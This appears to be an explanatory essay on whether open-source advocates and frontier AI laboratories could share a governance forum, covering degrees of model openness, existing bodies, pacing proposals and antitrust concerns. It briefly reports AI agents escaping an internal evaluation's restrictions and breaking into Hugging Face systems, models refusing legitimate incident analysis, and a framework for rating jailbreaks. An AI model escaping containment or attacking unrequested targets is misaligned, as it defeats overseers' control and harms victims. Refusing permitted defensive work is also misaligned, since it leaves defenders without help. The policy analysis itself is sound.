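# Can open-source advocates and large AI laboratories share a governance forum for frontier AI?

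## The parties, the degrees of openness and the existing forums

Governance forums for frontier AI are standing bodies where organisations share information about the most capable AI models, agree on how to handle them, or make rules for them. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Frontier laboratories are the companies that train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Most sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves private. Open-source advocates are nonprofits, researchers and companies that argue for publishing models so that anyone can run, study and change them.

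Open-source advocates and large AI laboratories both want a say in how developers release, test and publicly describe frontier models, and they have mostly built separate bodies to get it. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In December of that year, more than 50 organisations led by IBM and Meta announced the AI Alliance. Weiss (2023), in *IBM, Meta, and more than 50 others launch alliance*, saw it as a challenge to OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Nvidia and its partners launched the Open Secure AI Alliance in July 2026 without Google, Anthropic or OpenAI on the list of members, as Infosecurity Magazine noted in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*. A single forum for both camps would have to settle or work around their disagreements, starting with what "open" means.

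### Model weights

A large language model is a long calculation that turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and ends with a probability for each possible next word. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random. During training, the developer feeds in vast amounts of text, measures the error in each prediction, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The trained weights hold what the model has learned.

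Training produces a file of numbers, called weights. A frontier laboratory needs months and thousands of specialised chips to produce this file, but anyone who has it can copy it as easily as any other large file. With enough computing power, they can also run the model, continue its training on their own examples (fine-tuning) at a small fraction of the original cost, or round the weights to fewer digits (quantization) so that the model runs faster with some loss of precision. But they cannot tell from the weights which texts the developer used or how the training went, so they can use the model fully without being able to rebuild it or check what went into it.

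### From a private model to open-source AI

Developers choose how much of a model to release. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes a spectrum from closed through open-weight to open-source models. Questions of governance require finer distinctions among closed models.

A company may train a model and use it only in-house. Outsiders can then do nothing with the model and know only what the company chooses to publish about it. The developer gives no one else control over the model, although it can still lose some control by accident. In July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI models got around the restrictions of an internal evaluation and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets.

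Most people use frontier models through an online service, either a website or an interface that lets other software send requests. The model runs on the developer's computers, so outsiders can use it, build products on it and test it with questions, but they cannot look inside. The developer can record or block requests, suspend an account, replace the model overnight or withdraw it. It loses control of the answers once it sends them, and a competitor can collect enough of them to train its own model, a practice known as distillation. The developer's terms of use may forbid this, but a competitor that collects answers slowly is hard to catch.

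Developers can also limit access to approved users, often giving each of them more than ordinary customers get. A laboratory might let selected security firms use a version with fewer refusals, or let outside testers see what ordinary customers cannot. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reproduces a September 2026 promise by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to give third-party evaluators permanent access at the level of an employee. The developer chooses the approved users and can remove them, but it depends on them to behave as they agreed. Both kinds of access count as restricted release so long as the weights stay private. If approved users receive the weights themselves, one careless user can make them public. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within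 about a week somebody had put them on a public file-sharing network.

Anyone can download an open-weight model. They can run it on their own machines, offline and without telling anybody, and they can adapt it to a special task and pass on the altered version. The developer cannot see what users ask, suspend them, correct a fault in downloaded copies, or take the model back. A licence may set conditions, but to enforce them the developer has to find the person who breaks them and go to court. Users can also train out the developer's safeguards. *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Nvidia, whose chips run many of these models, conceded this at the launch of its alliance while arguing that closed systems carry similar risks.

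The July break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the practical difference between using a model as a service and having its weights. Hugging Face first turned to two Anthropic models, Claude Opus and Fable, to work out what the intruding agents had done. Brookings notes that both refused much of the work because their safeguards blocked the analysis of attacks as well as attacks themselves. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on its own infrastructure, where no outside firm's refusals applied, though an attacker with the same weights would have had the same freedom.

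Open-source AI asks for more than weights. The usual reference is the definition of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998. Its version for AI dates from October 2024, and version 1.0 was still the one on its site in December 2026, when the Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026) appeared there. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, summarise its test as four freedoms. Anyone must be able to:

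- use the system for any purpose without asking permission;
- study how it works and inspect its components;
- modify it for any purpose, including to change its output;
- share it with others, altered or not, for any purpose.

To make these freedoms real, the developer has to publish its code and information about its training data along with the weights, though it need not publish the data itself. OSI settled for "sufficiently detailed information" about the data, enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and this compromise remains in dispute. Those who want the data itself argue that it is the equivalent of source code in ordinary software, since the weights derive from it. Their opponents reply that developers often have no right to republish what they trained on, and that some of it is private. At this last step, the developer discloses how it made the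 model as well as the model itself. Rivals can rebuild the model and improve on it, and critics can check the information about the data for material that should not have been included.

Public debate often treats the two steps as one and calls any downloadable model "open source". Meta's Llama 2 is the standard example. Meta released its weights, but Smith and colleagues point out that neither OSI nor the European Union recognises it as open source. Its licence required very large companies to ask Meta for permission, which fails the test of free use. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went further with its R1 model by describing its training methods, but it too withheld the training data. Critics use the term "open-washing" for companies that present themselves as open while withholding what outsiders would need to scrutinise their models.

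### The groups behind the phrase "open-source advocates"

The nonprofits and academics in this camp come closest to wanting full openness. The Allen Institute for AI, a research nonprofit, has released complete models with the tools for evaluating them, and a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Boltz-1, a biology model, with its training data. Smith and colleagues observe that such projects get less attention and use than the large companies' models. Even here there is little agreement. Smith and colleagues, who include staff of OSI and of Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, held a workshop with people from several sectors on what responsible openness should look like. Participants shared broad hopes but disagreed about the means: whether openness is a goal in itself or a tool, whether to publish more or to help people use what is already public, whether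 to make openness compulsory, and whether it does any good without further rules.

Companies that release weights have narrower aims. Brookings lists Poolside and Reflection in the United States, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China, and Mistral in France, and says that firms in this field earn money by adapting models for customers, hosting them and selling agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). These companies need the freedom to publish weights but have little reason to want a rule requiring them to publish data and training methods too. On that point, the OSI definition conflicts with their interests about as much as it does with OpenAI's.

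A third interest belongs to firms that sell chips, servers or hosting. Nvidia, IBM, Dell and AMD can profit when a customer runs a free model on hardware it has to buy or rent. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* says fairly directly that, with many capable models to build on, "rivalry extends beyond model developers to chips, applications, and services". Nvidia also sells to the closed laboratories, and its announcement of the alliance said that the world needs both closed and open models (quoted in Raj, *Nvidia forms 37-member AI safety alliance with Microsoft, SpaceX, Palantir*).

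Rights groups, consumer groups and anti-monopoly campaigners do not sell models. Those who favour openness tend to do so because outsiders can audit a published model and because publication reduces the control of a few firms. Their support for openness is therefore conditional. An open-weight model can carry its developer's censorship (Smith and colleagues cite users who found that DeepSeek's model would not discuss Tiananmen Square), and a group that represents people whom a release might harm has no duty to defend that release. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, shows how such a group can be independent of both camps. He told Tom's Hardware that many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", and added that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

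### How the laboratories differ

The divide between open and closed AI companies was clearer in 2023. Weiss reported at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google let researchers fully download their models. Meta, by contrast, had released Llama 2 and was joining IBM's alliance. Google began publishing the weights of its smaller Gemma models in February 2024, and OpenAI published two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Both companies still sell their strongest models as a service, which is the only way Anthropic offers Claude.

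The laboratories' commercial positions explain part of this. A company that lives on subscriptions and paid requests loses customers when a free model comes near its own in quality. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, that the gap between the leading closed American models and open-weight competitors had shrunk to just over four months by September 2026. Meta earns its money from advertising and so risks less by giving a model away. A proposal about release, from either camp, therefore usually favours the business of the firm that makes it, though this does not show that anyone's stated reasons are false.

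The companies also disagree about common rules, but the split differs from the one over openness. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body backed by the US government, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has asked Washington for formal standards and a regulator. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination and says each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies planned to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, at the end of the year or early in 2027. Google and OpenAI therefore want common standards and Meta does not, although all three publish at least some weights. Microsoft is on both sides of the split over openness, as a founder of both the Frontier Model Forum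 and the Open Secure AI Alliance.

### Four jobs for a forum

The existing forums do quite different jobs. The simplest is sharing information among members about attacks, failures and dangerous capabilities, usually in confidence. This is one of the Frontier Model Forum's three mandates. The Open Secure AI Alliance has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange to collect reports of incidents and near misses confidentially, warn those affected, and turn repeated failures into common safeguards. Sharing information this way requires members to trust each other, but not to agree on whether to publish weights.

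A forum can also agree on practices, such as how to test a model, what to document and which technical formats to use. For example, members of the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, work on open protocols that let agents from different suppliers connect to the same tools. The Partnership on AI, which several large technology companies founded in 2016, has written guidance on how to deploy large models. It is a multi-stakeholder body, with seats for academic and civil society organisations as well as companies.

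Members of a shared forum would find it harder to speak to governments together, because that requires a common position. The Frontier Model Forum does not lobby, although it passes safety information to officials. Avcioglu reports that the Open Secure AI Alliance launched with an appeal to governments to treat open models as defensive assets and to refrain from broad restrictions on them. A closed laboratory that wants rules for releasing the weights of powerful models could hardly endorse that appeal.

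A forum's most demanding job is to bind its members by penalising firms that break its rules. Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-run body that writes rules for American brokers and can fine or expel them. No AI body has such powers yet. The Frontier Model Forum has entry requirements, and its *Membership* page asks applicants for safety reviews that may delay or suspend a release. The White House Accord, which six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight but is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). In December the signatories and the administration set deadlines for it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026 and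 minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but mentions no penalty for a company that misses these deadlines.

Two camps can therefore share a forum for one job and need separate forums for another. They already share the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found and which has since admitted Red Hat and Huawei (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). None of these companies had to change its position on open weights to work on a protocol. The degrees of openness begin to matter when rules are binding. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all signed the Paris call for AI safety and security, a November 2026 declaration that commits companies to shut down their systems when things go wrong. OpenAI can do that for a model that runs only on computers it controls. Mistral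 can do it for its own service, but not for weights that other people have downloaded. A forum with the power to enforce the commitment would have to decide whether it covers downloaded weights or only the systems a company controls.

The table leaves out the Paris call and the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed in Britain (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*), because both are pledges with no standing body behind them. It includes the White House Accord because its signatories still meet officials to discuss how to carry it out. Two of the younger bodies have grown fast. The Open Secure AI Alliance went from 37 members to more than 120 within about a week, by SiliconANGLE's count (*Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120*, 2026), and the Agentic AI Foundation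 had 305 by October, according to EconoTimes (*Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge*, 2026). Most of the foundation's members are companies, but its associate members include Consumer Reports, several universities and the US Army (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

**The main bodies as of December 2026**

| Body | Founded | Kinds of member | Jobs | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
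| Frontier Model Forum | 2023 | Frontier developers | Share information; agree practices | Board of member firms' representatives |
| AI Alliance | December 2023 | Companies, start-ups, universities, foundations | Agree practices | Founders had not settled this at the 2023 launch |
| Partnership on AI | 2016 | Companies, universities, civil society, media | Share information; agree practices | Board with company and nonprofit members |
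| Open Secure AI Alliance | July 2026 | Mostly companies; open to researchers and governments | Share information (proposed); agree practices; speak to governments | Linux Foundation project; no board on its home page |
| Agentic AI Foundation | December 2025 | Companies in paid tiers; universities, public bodies and nonprofits as associates | Agree practices | Governing board, with a chair from Amazon Web Services |
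| White House Accord signatories | September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Agree practices; speak to governments; voluntary commitments with dates | The six companies, together with the administration's AI task force |

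## The case for a small forum of frontier developers

The laboratories' first argument for meeting among themselves is that they hold the findings worth sharing. A company that trains a frontier model can test it before release and, after launch, see how people try to get round its safeguards and which attempts succeed. Two such companies can learn from each other. An organisation that has never run a frontier model has less to contribute, and each additional participant increases the risk that a working method of attack will leak.

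The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes one product of this kind of cooperation, a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. A jailbreak is a reproducible technique that unlocks something a model's safeguards should withhold. Security experts from the member companies wrote the method because, without a common scale, one company may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another ignores it. An assessor scores how much capability the jailbreak gives an attacker, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The combined scores place the jailbreak in a tier. The Forum does not yet know whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026. Outsiders can therefore influence the next version, though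 the Forum will consult its members when it reviews the comments.

A small group should also be able to agree quickly, though the evidence is mixed. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* described an attempt at cooperation between just two companies, the smallest number a forum could have. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, adds that the deal fell through after reaching the contract stage. Rivals may be reluctant to open their systems to each other even in a small group.

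Developers also don't hold all the relevant findings. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company itself held much of the evidence. Its own analysis covered more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. The laboratories' claim is strongest for the period before release, when nobody else has the model.

Their remaining argument is that a laboratory warned of a new jailbreak can change its service or switch the model off, but a developer cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. In the laboratories' view, all the important decisions about an open-weight model therefore come before release, and the people making those decisions need the test results that the laboratories hold.

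### Who could join the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum admits companies based on their capability, record of safety work and willingness to contribute. In June 2025, its membership page listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

To meet the capability criterion, a firm must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months, judged by ordinary benchmarks or by tests of high-risk capabilities. An applicant in December 2026 therefore has to beat only models that were already in wide use by December 2025, and can be some way behind the current leaders. If Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap between closed and open-weight models is roughly right, the strongest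 open-weight developers meet the criterion with months to spare. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, and Z.ai are plausible examples, though a model can do well on ordinary benchmarks and less well on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Other companies in the open camp would have to prove more. Mistral and Reflection AI train general-purpose models, but each would need one that outperforms every model at least a year old. Nvidia has the resources to train one. In March, NVIDIA (2026) announced a coalition with Mistral, Reflection AI, Perplexity, LangChain and others to develop an open model together, trained on Nvidia's computers. A strong result could support an application from Nvidia, but it would do less for a partner such as LangChain, which makes tools for building on other people's models.

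To meet the safety criterion, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must have review processes that can delay or suspend a model's deployment. It must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society. None of these requirements forbids publishing weights. Meta joined after releasing Llama 2, and Google and OpenAI have published weights as members. An open-weight developer can meet the review requirement by holding a model back until it passes, although after release it can suspend only the service it runs itself.

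The last criterion requires members to participate in workshops and commit to at least three years of financial support, which a well-funded company can manage.

Nonprofits and researchers fail the first criterion. The Open Source Initiative trains no models. The Allen Institute for AI trains models and publishes more about them than any member of the Forum does about its best ones, but to qualify it would have to match last year's best commercial systems on a research nonprofit's budget. A university group that specialises in finding faults in other people's models could not join, however good its findings. The criteria therefore sort applicants mainly by scale, so a large company that publishes weights could qualify, but most of the people who argue for openness on principle could not.

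Chinese developers would face a difficulty that the criteria do not mention. If Moonshot joined, Anthropic would have to share its knowledge of weaknesses with a company that the White House has accused of distilling an Anthropic model. An applicant also depends on an organisation that its competitors pay for and oversee. Members' fees fund the Forum, and representatives of the member firms make up its operating board, which oversees the executive director, Chris Meserole. The Forum has the American tax status that trade associations use, 501(c)(6). It says that its work benefits the public, but academia and civil society have no seat on the board.

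### Anthropic's position on open weights

In July 2026, reports suggested that US officials were considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Technology firms responded with a letter urging the government not to restrict open weights, and some people accused Anthropic, which had not signed, of wanting a ban to protect its business. On 27 July, Anthropic published a response by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models and that he regarded those without dangerous capabilities as a public good.

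He argues against a ban because it would leave two dangers untouched. He worries most about an authoritarian government having stronger AI than the United States, which it could use to gain military superiority or repress its own people. This danger exists whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret for its army. He also worries that criminals or terrorists will use a model for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the model will be badly aligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. He says open weights may make this second danger worse, because developers can hardly monitor them or keep guardrails on them, and cannot withdraw them. But a ban on use by legitimate American businesses would not stop an attacker, and would mostly shield American AI companies from competition.

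Amodei proposes three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling. He expects this to hold back the training of models that American law cannot reach.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

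He adds that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, since China has its own reasons to fear them.

Amodei accepts much of the industry letter, including that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejects its claims that open-weight models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he expects the reverse, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while a defence would take years to produce and distribute. He does not claim to have settled either question and wants tests before release to do so. He also mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio that might make open-weight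 models safer.

This leaves more common ground with open-source developers than the row over the letter suggested, but the tests are a difficulty. A closed model comes with filters and monitoring that its developer runs, and a tester could reasonably examine the whole package. With an open-weight model, the tester has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Two equally capable models could then get different results on the same test. Whoever writes the test will have to choose between two views of that outcome. Open-source advocates could call it discrimination, and Anthropic could answer that the test had measured a real difference.

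OpenAI and Google were not among the 25 companies that signed the letter on Friday 24 July, but The Next Web reports that both had added their names by Monday. Anthropic was then the only large frontier laboratory that had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* observed that this left it alone in defending a business model on which all three still depend. Signing required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter was addressed to the government and they could go on selling their best models as a service.

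Anthropic's refusal also has a commercial side. Bill Gurley of the venture capital firm Benchmark said that open weights compete with Anthropic's corporate strategy, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers have trained cheaper models on Claude's answers. Its safety argument may still be correct. The episode shows that the closed laboratories disagree about open weights, even when they sell their products in much the same way.

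### Access for approved users

Instead of publishing a powerful model, laboratories can choose who may use it. Anthropic does this for computer security through Project Glasswing. It vets organisations and gives those it accepts early use of its cyber models, but not the weights, so that they can find and repair software flaws before attackers find them.

OpenAI has a parallel scheme called Daybreak. On 1 December 2026, it and Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced that eligible AWS customers could use a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. Mynavi News' *OpenAIとAWSが協業拡大、サイバーセキュリティ向けAIモデル「GPT-6 Cyber」をBedrockで提供* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan Chase, which uses OpenAI's cyber models to run test attacks on its own systems, while its security team makes the final decision on any change. OpenAI is also offering up to $25 million in credits to customers in critical services, capped at $50,000 each.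 The full $25 million would cover 500 organisations if each received the maximum.

In the laboratories' view, this gives defenders a head start without giving attackers the same tool. But access then depends on the developer and on any government that can give it orders. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from that model and from Mythos 5. According to The Next Web, Anthropic could not practically sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide. Axios reported that they stayed off for nearly three weeks. About 100 security specialists signed a letter complaining that the order had taken the best models away from defenders.

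Anthropic objected too, saying that the capability behind the order was widely available from other models, including one of OpenAI's. According to The Next Web, this was the open-weights camp's own argument that a restriction removes a capability only from people who obey it. But it noted that Anthropic was asking to keep selling a model under its own control, which is a much smaller request than permission to publish one. The June order shows a benefit and a drawback of restricted release. The models could be withdrawn when the government saw a danger, but users who had done nothing wrong lost them too.

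### From an open letter to deadlines

The first large call for coordination in 2026 came from employees of rival laboratories, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that 1,324 employees of frontier companies signed, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories did not propose a forum of companies.

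Amodei (2026) gave the companies a larger role in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He offered two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. A pause would have made little sense in 2023, he argued, because researchers had little to learn from the weak models of the time. They could now learn a great deal from newer models, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

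Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, every frontier company would admit outside evaluators to check its promises and report incidents, as Anthropic committed to do immediately. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The second step most resembles a small forum, and Amodei concedes that parts of it are "legally challenging" and need government support. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX backed his call the same day. A few days later, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*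 (2026).

Four members of the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, also signed the government-sponsored White House Accord of 29 September. SpaceX and Nvidia signed it too, but forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not. The six signatories and the administration's AI task force set the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards at a meeting on 3 December. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is also to form an internal team and announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Each company picks its own auditor, and by 31 January 2027 an independent committee of its own board is supposed to have met to review compliance. Open-source nonprofits and universities have no part in the arrangement.

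On 30 November, three days before that meeting, Anthropic and OpenAI both published new proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) moved from voluntary steps towards law, proposing five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human guidance, and pacing of the frontier in general. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), companies would assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed independent bodies would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of any model that was too dangerous.

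Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its weights and improve alignment work. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research on stronger ones. Smaller internal research continues during the delay. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion according to UA.News. Its public shareholders now bear the cost of a delay and would gain if rivals had to accept one too.

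OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, appeared a few hours after Amodei's essay. It offers a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. The two companies had moved closer on the need for common rules, though OpenAI emphasizes limiting how capable AI becomes, while Anthropic emphasizes how fast its capabilities grow.

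### Could the group act as a cartel?

When companies agree to slow down together, they agree to produce less, which raises concerns under competition law whatever their motives. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a pacing agreement could count as a restriction of output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements between rivals. An existing statute on joint research and production gives only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations.

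The request met a hostile reception. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of firms that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from challengers. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has his own interest in the matter because he runs a smaller competitor. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. The scope of the request is in dispute, since Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes approaches to Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover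 a coordinated slowdown.

Critics charge that Anthropic seeks rules to keep rivals out. Amodei replied in August that the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier firms and favour smaller ones, and Fortune (2026) reports that he pointed to exemptions for companies below a certain size. That is a fair reply for start-ups, but it is weaker for an open-weight developer whose model is good enough to count as frontier, because that developer would face the full rules with less money.

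OpenAI replies that the companies need no waiver to talk about safety. Several officials agree. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division of the Department of Justice, as offering a meeting to any frontier laboratory with a concern. Jonathan Kanter, who once held that post, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate work on safety and security. In 2014 the department and the FTC said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems if firms kept it separate from information on prices, output, customers and plans. The Frontier Model Forum's jailbreak ratings fit that description well.

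Mondaq doubts that the 2014 statement covers an agreement on when to train or release a model. Anthropic could delay its training by six weeks without asking anyone. If OpenAI and Google had promised to match the delay, the three would have been limiting their output by agreement. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, thinks that even this could be lawful, since preventing a catastrophe protects future output and the law tolerates restraints that serve a legitimate joint purpose. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, is less confident. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he says that the companies made their position more difficult by talking about a slowdown, when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together, with slower releases as a consequence.

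A common safety standard can become anticompetitive. Clubic reports that European carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. A forum of AI developers could avoid this by setting a minimum standard that each member is free to exceed.

American companies planning a collaboration can also describe it to the Justice Department in a business review, and the department states whether it would object. Mondaq advises them to define the work narrowly, leave commercial decisions with each firm and consider whom the arrangement might exclude. The last piece of advice is hard for a small forum to follow. Keeping membership small protects confidences, but it gives excluded developers a stronger complaint if members write standards that every developer has to meet. The cartel objection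 is therefore weak against exchanging technical warnings but strong against agreeing on pace or release, unless a government makes the decision.

### The developers outside the group

A small forum can also fail because developers outside it carry on. If every member keeps its best weights private but one outsider publishes a comparable model, the public still gets the capability. Worse, the members could not undo the release, a problem with published weights that the laboratories themselves raise. Moonshot published Kimi K3 the same summer the Americans were debating restraint.

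Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, applies this objection to the whole idea of a domestic slowdown. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible and a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to develop powerful AI first. They disagree about how much time safety research needs. If a year or two is enough, as Amodei hopes, a few companies with a lead can secure some of that time by themselves, but they cannot if the research takes as long as Lifland expects.

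Amodei says that responsible practices spread to ordinary commercial rivals through recruitment. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and once a few have done so, those companies take an interest in it. This is his account of his own company's influence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but points out that Anthropic also leads by racing, which encourages others to race.

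Amodei relies on governments to deal with developers that no recruit will persuade. Chip controls and action against distillation are supposed to slow Chinese developers, and mandatory tests would apply to everyone above the threshold. He now says that only law can secure compliance across the industry, and he wants any federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. This answers the objection by giving up part of the case for a small forum. Its members can still share warnings and draft tests, but only a public authority can make rules that bind Moonshot, Mistral or Nvidia, and those companies will want to be heard before it makes them.

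## The open-source case against closed release and closed rule-making

Open-source advocates make two objections to leaving frontier AI to a few laboratories. They believe the public is safer and better off when anyone can download capable models. They also distrust rules written by companies that keep their best models private. Someone could accept the second objection without the first, agreeing that some weights should stay private but refusing to let OpenAI, Google and Anthropic decide which ones.

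Both objections became urgent in July 2026, after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*, officials in Washington were reportedly considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order on open models. About a week after Kimi K3 appeared, a group of technology companies published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It appeals to American competitiveness, but Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that it never mentions China or Moonshot.

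### The letter of 24 July 2026

The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral, Palantir, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and two nonprofits, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. As more companies signed, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories on 25 July, including OpenAI, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* reported nearly 150 a few days later.

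Microsoft's dated signature page, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Google, OpenAI, Amazon, AMD and Intel. The Hindustan Times calls xAI a signatory, but the name on Microsoft's page is SpaceX. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) reports that Elon Musk endorsed the letter on its first day, though he did so in a post on X rather than by signing. Anthropic and the Open Source Initiative are not on the list.

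The letter starts from the history of open-source software, which now runs much of the internet and many government systems. The signatories infer that American leadership in AI will depend less on who has the best single model than on how widely the rest of the economy uses AI. A university or a small company can build on a downloaded model without training one, and can save expensive frontier models for the problems that need them. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), by Mozilla, which signed the letter, offers some support for the argument about price. At the start of September, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used capability index, at 60% of the price. Mozilla adds that the gap resets with every release cycle, so the figure goes out of date quickly.

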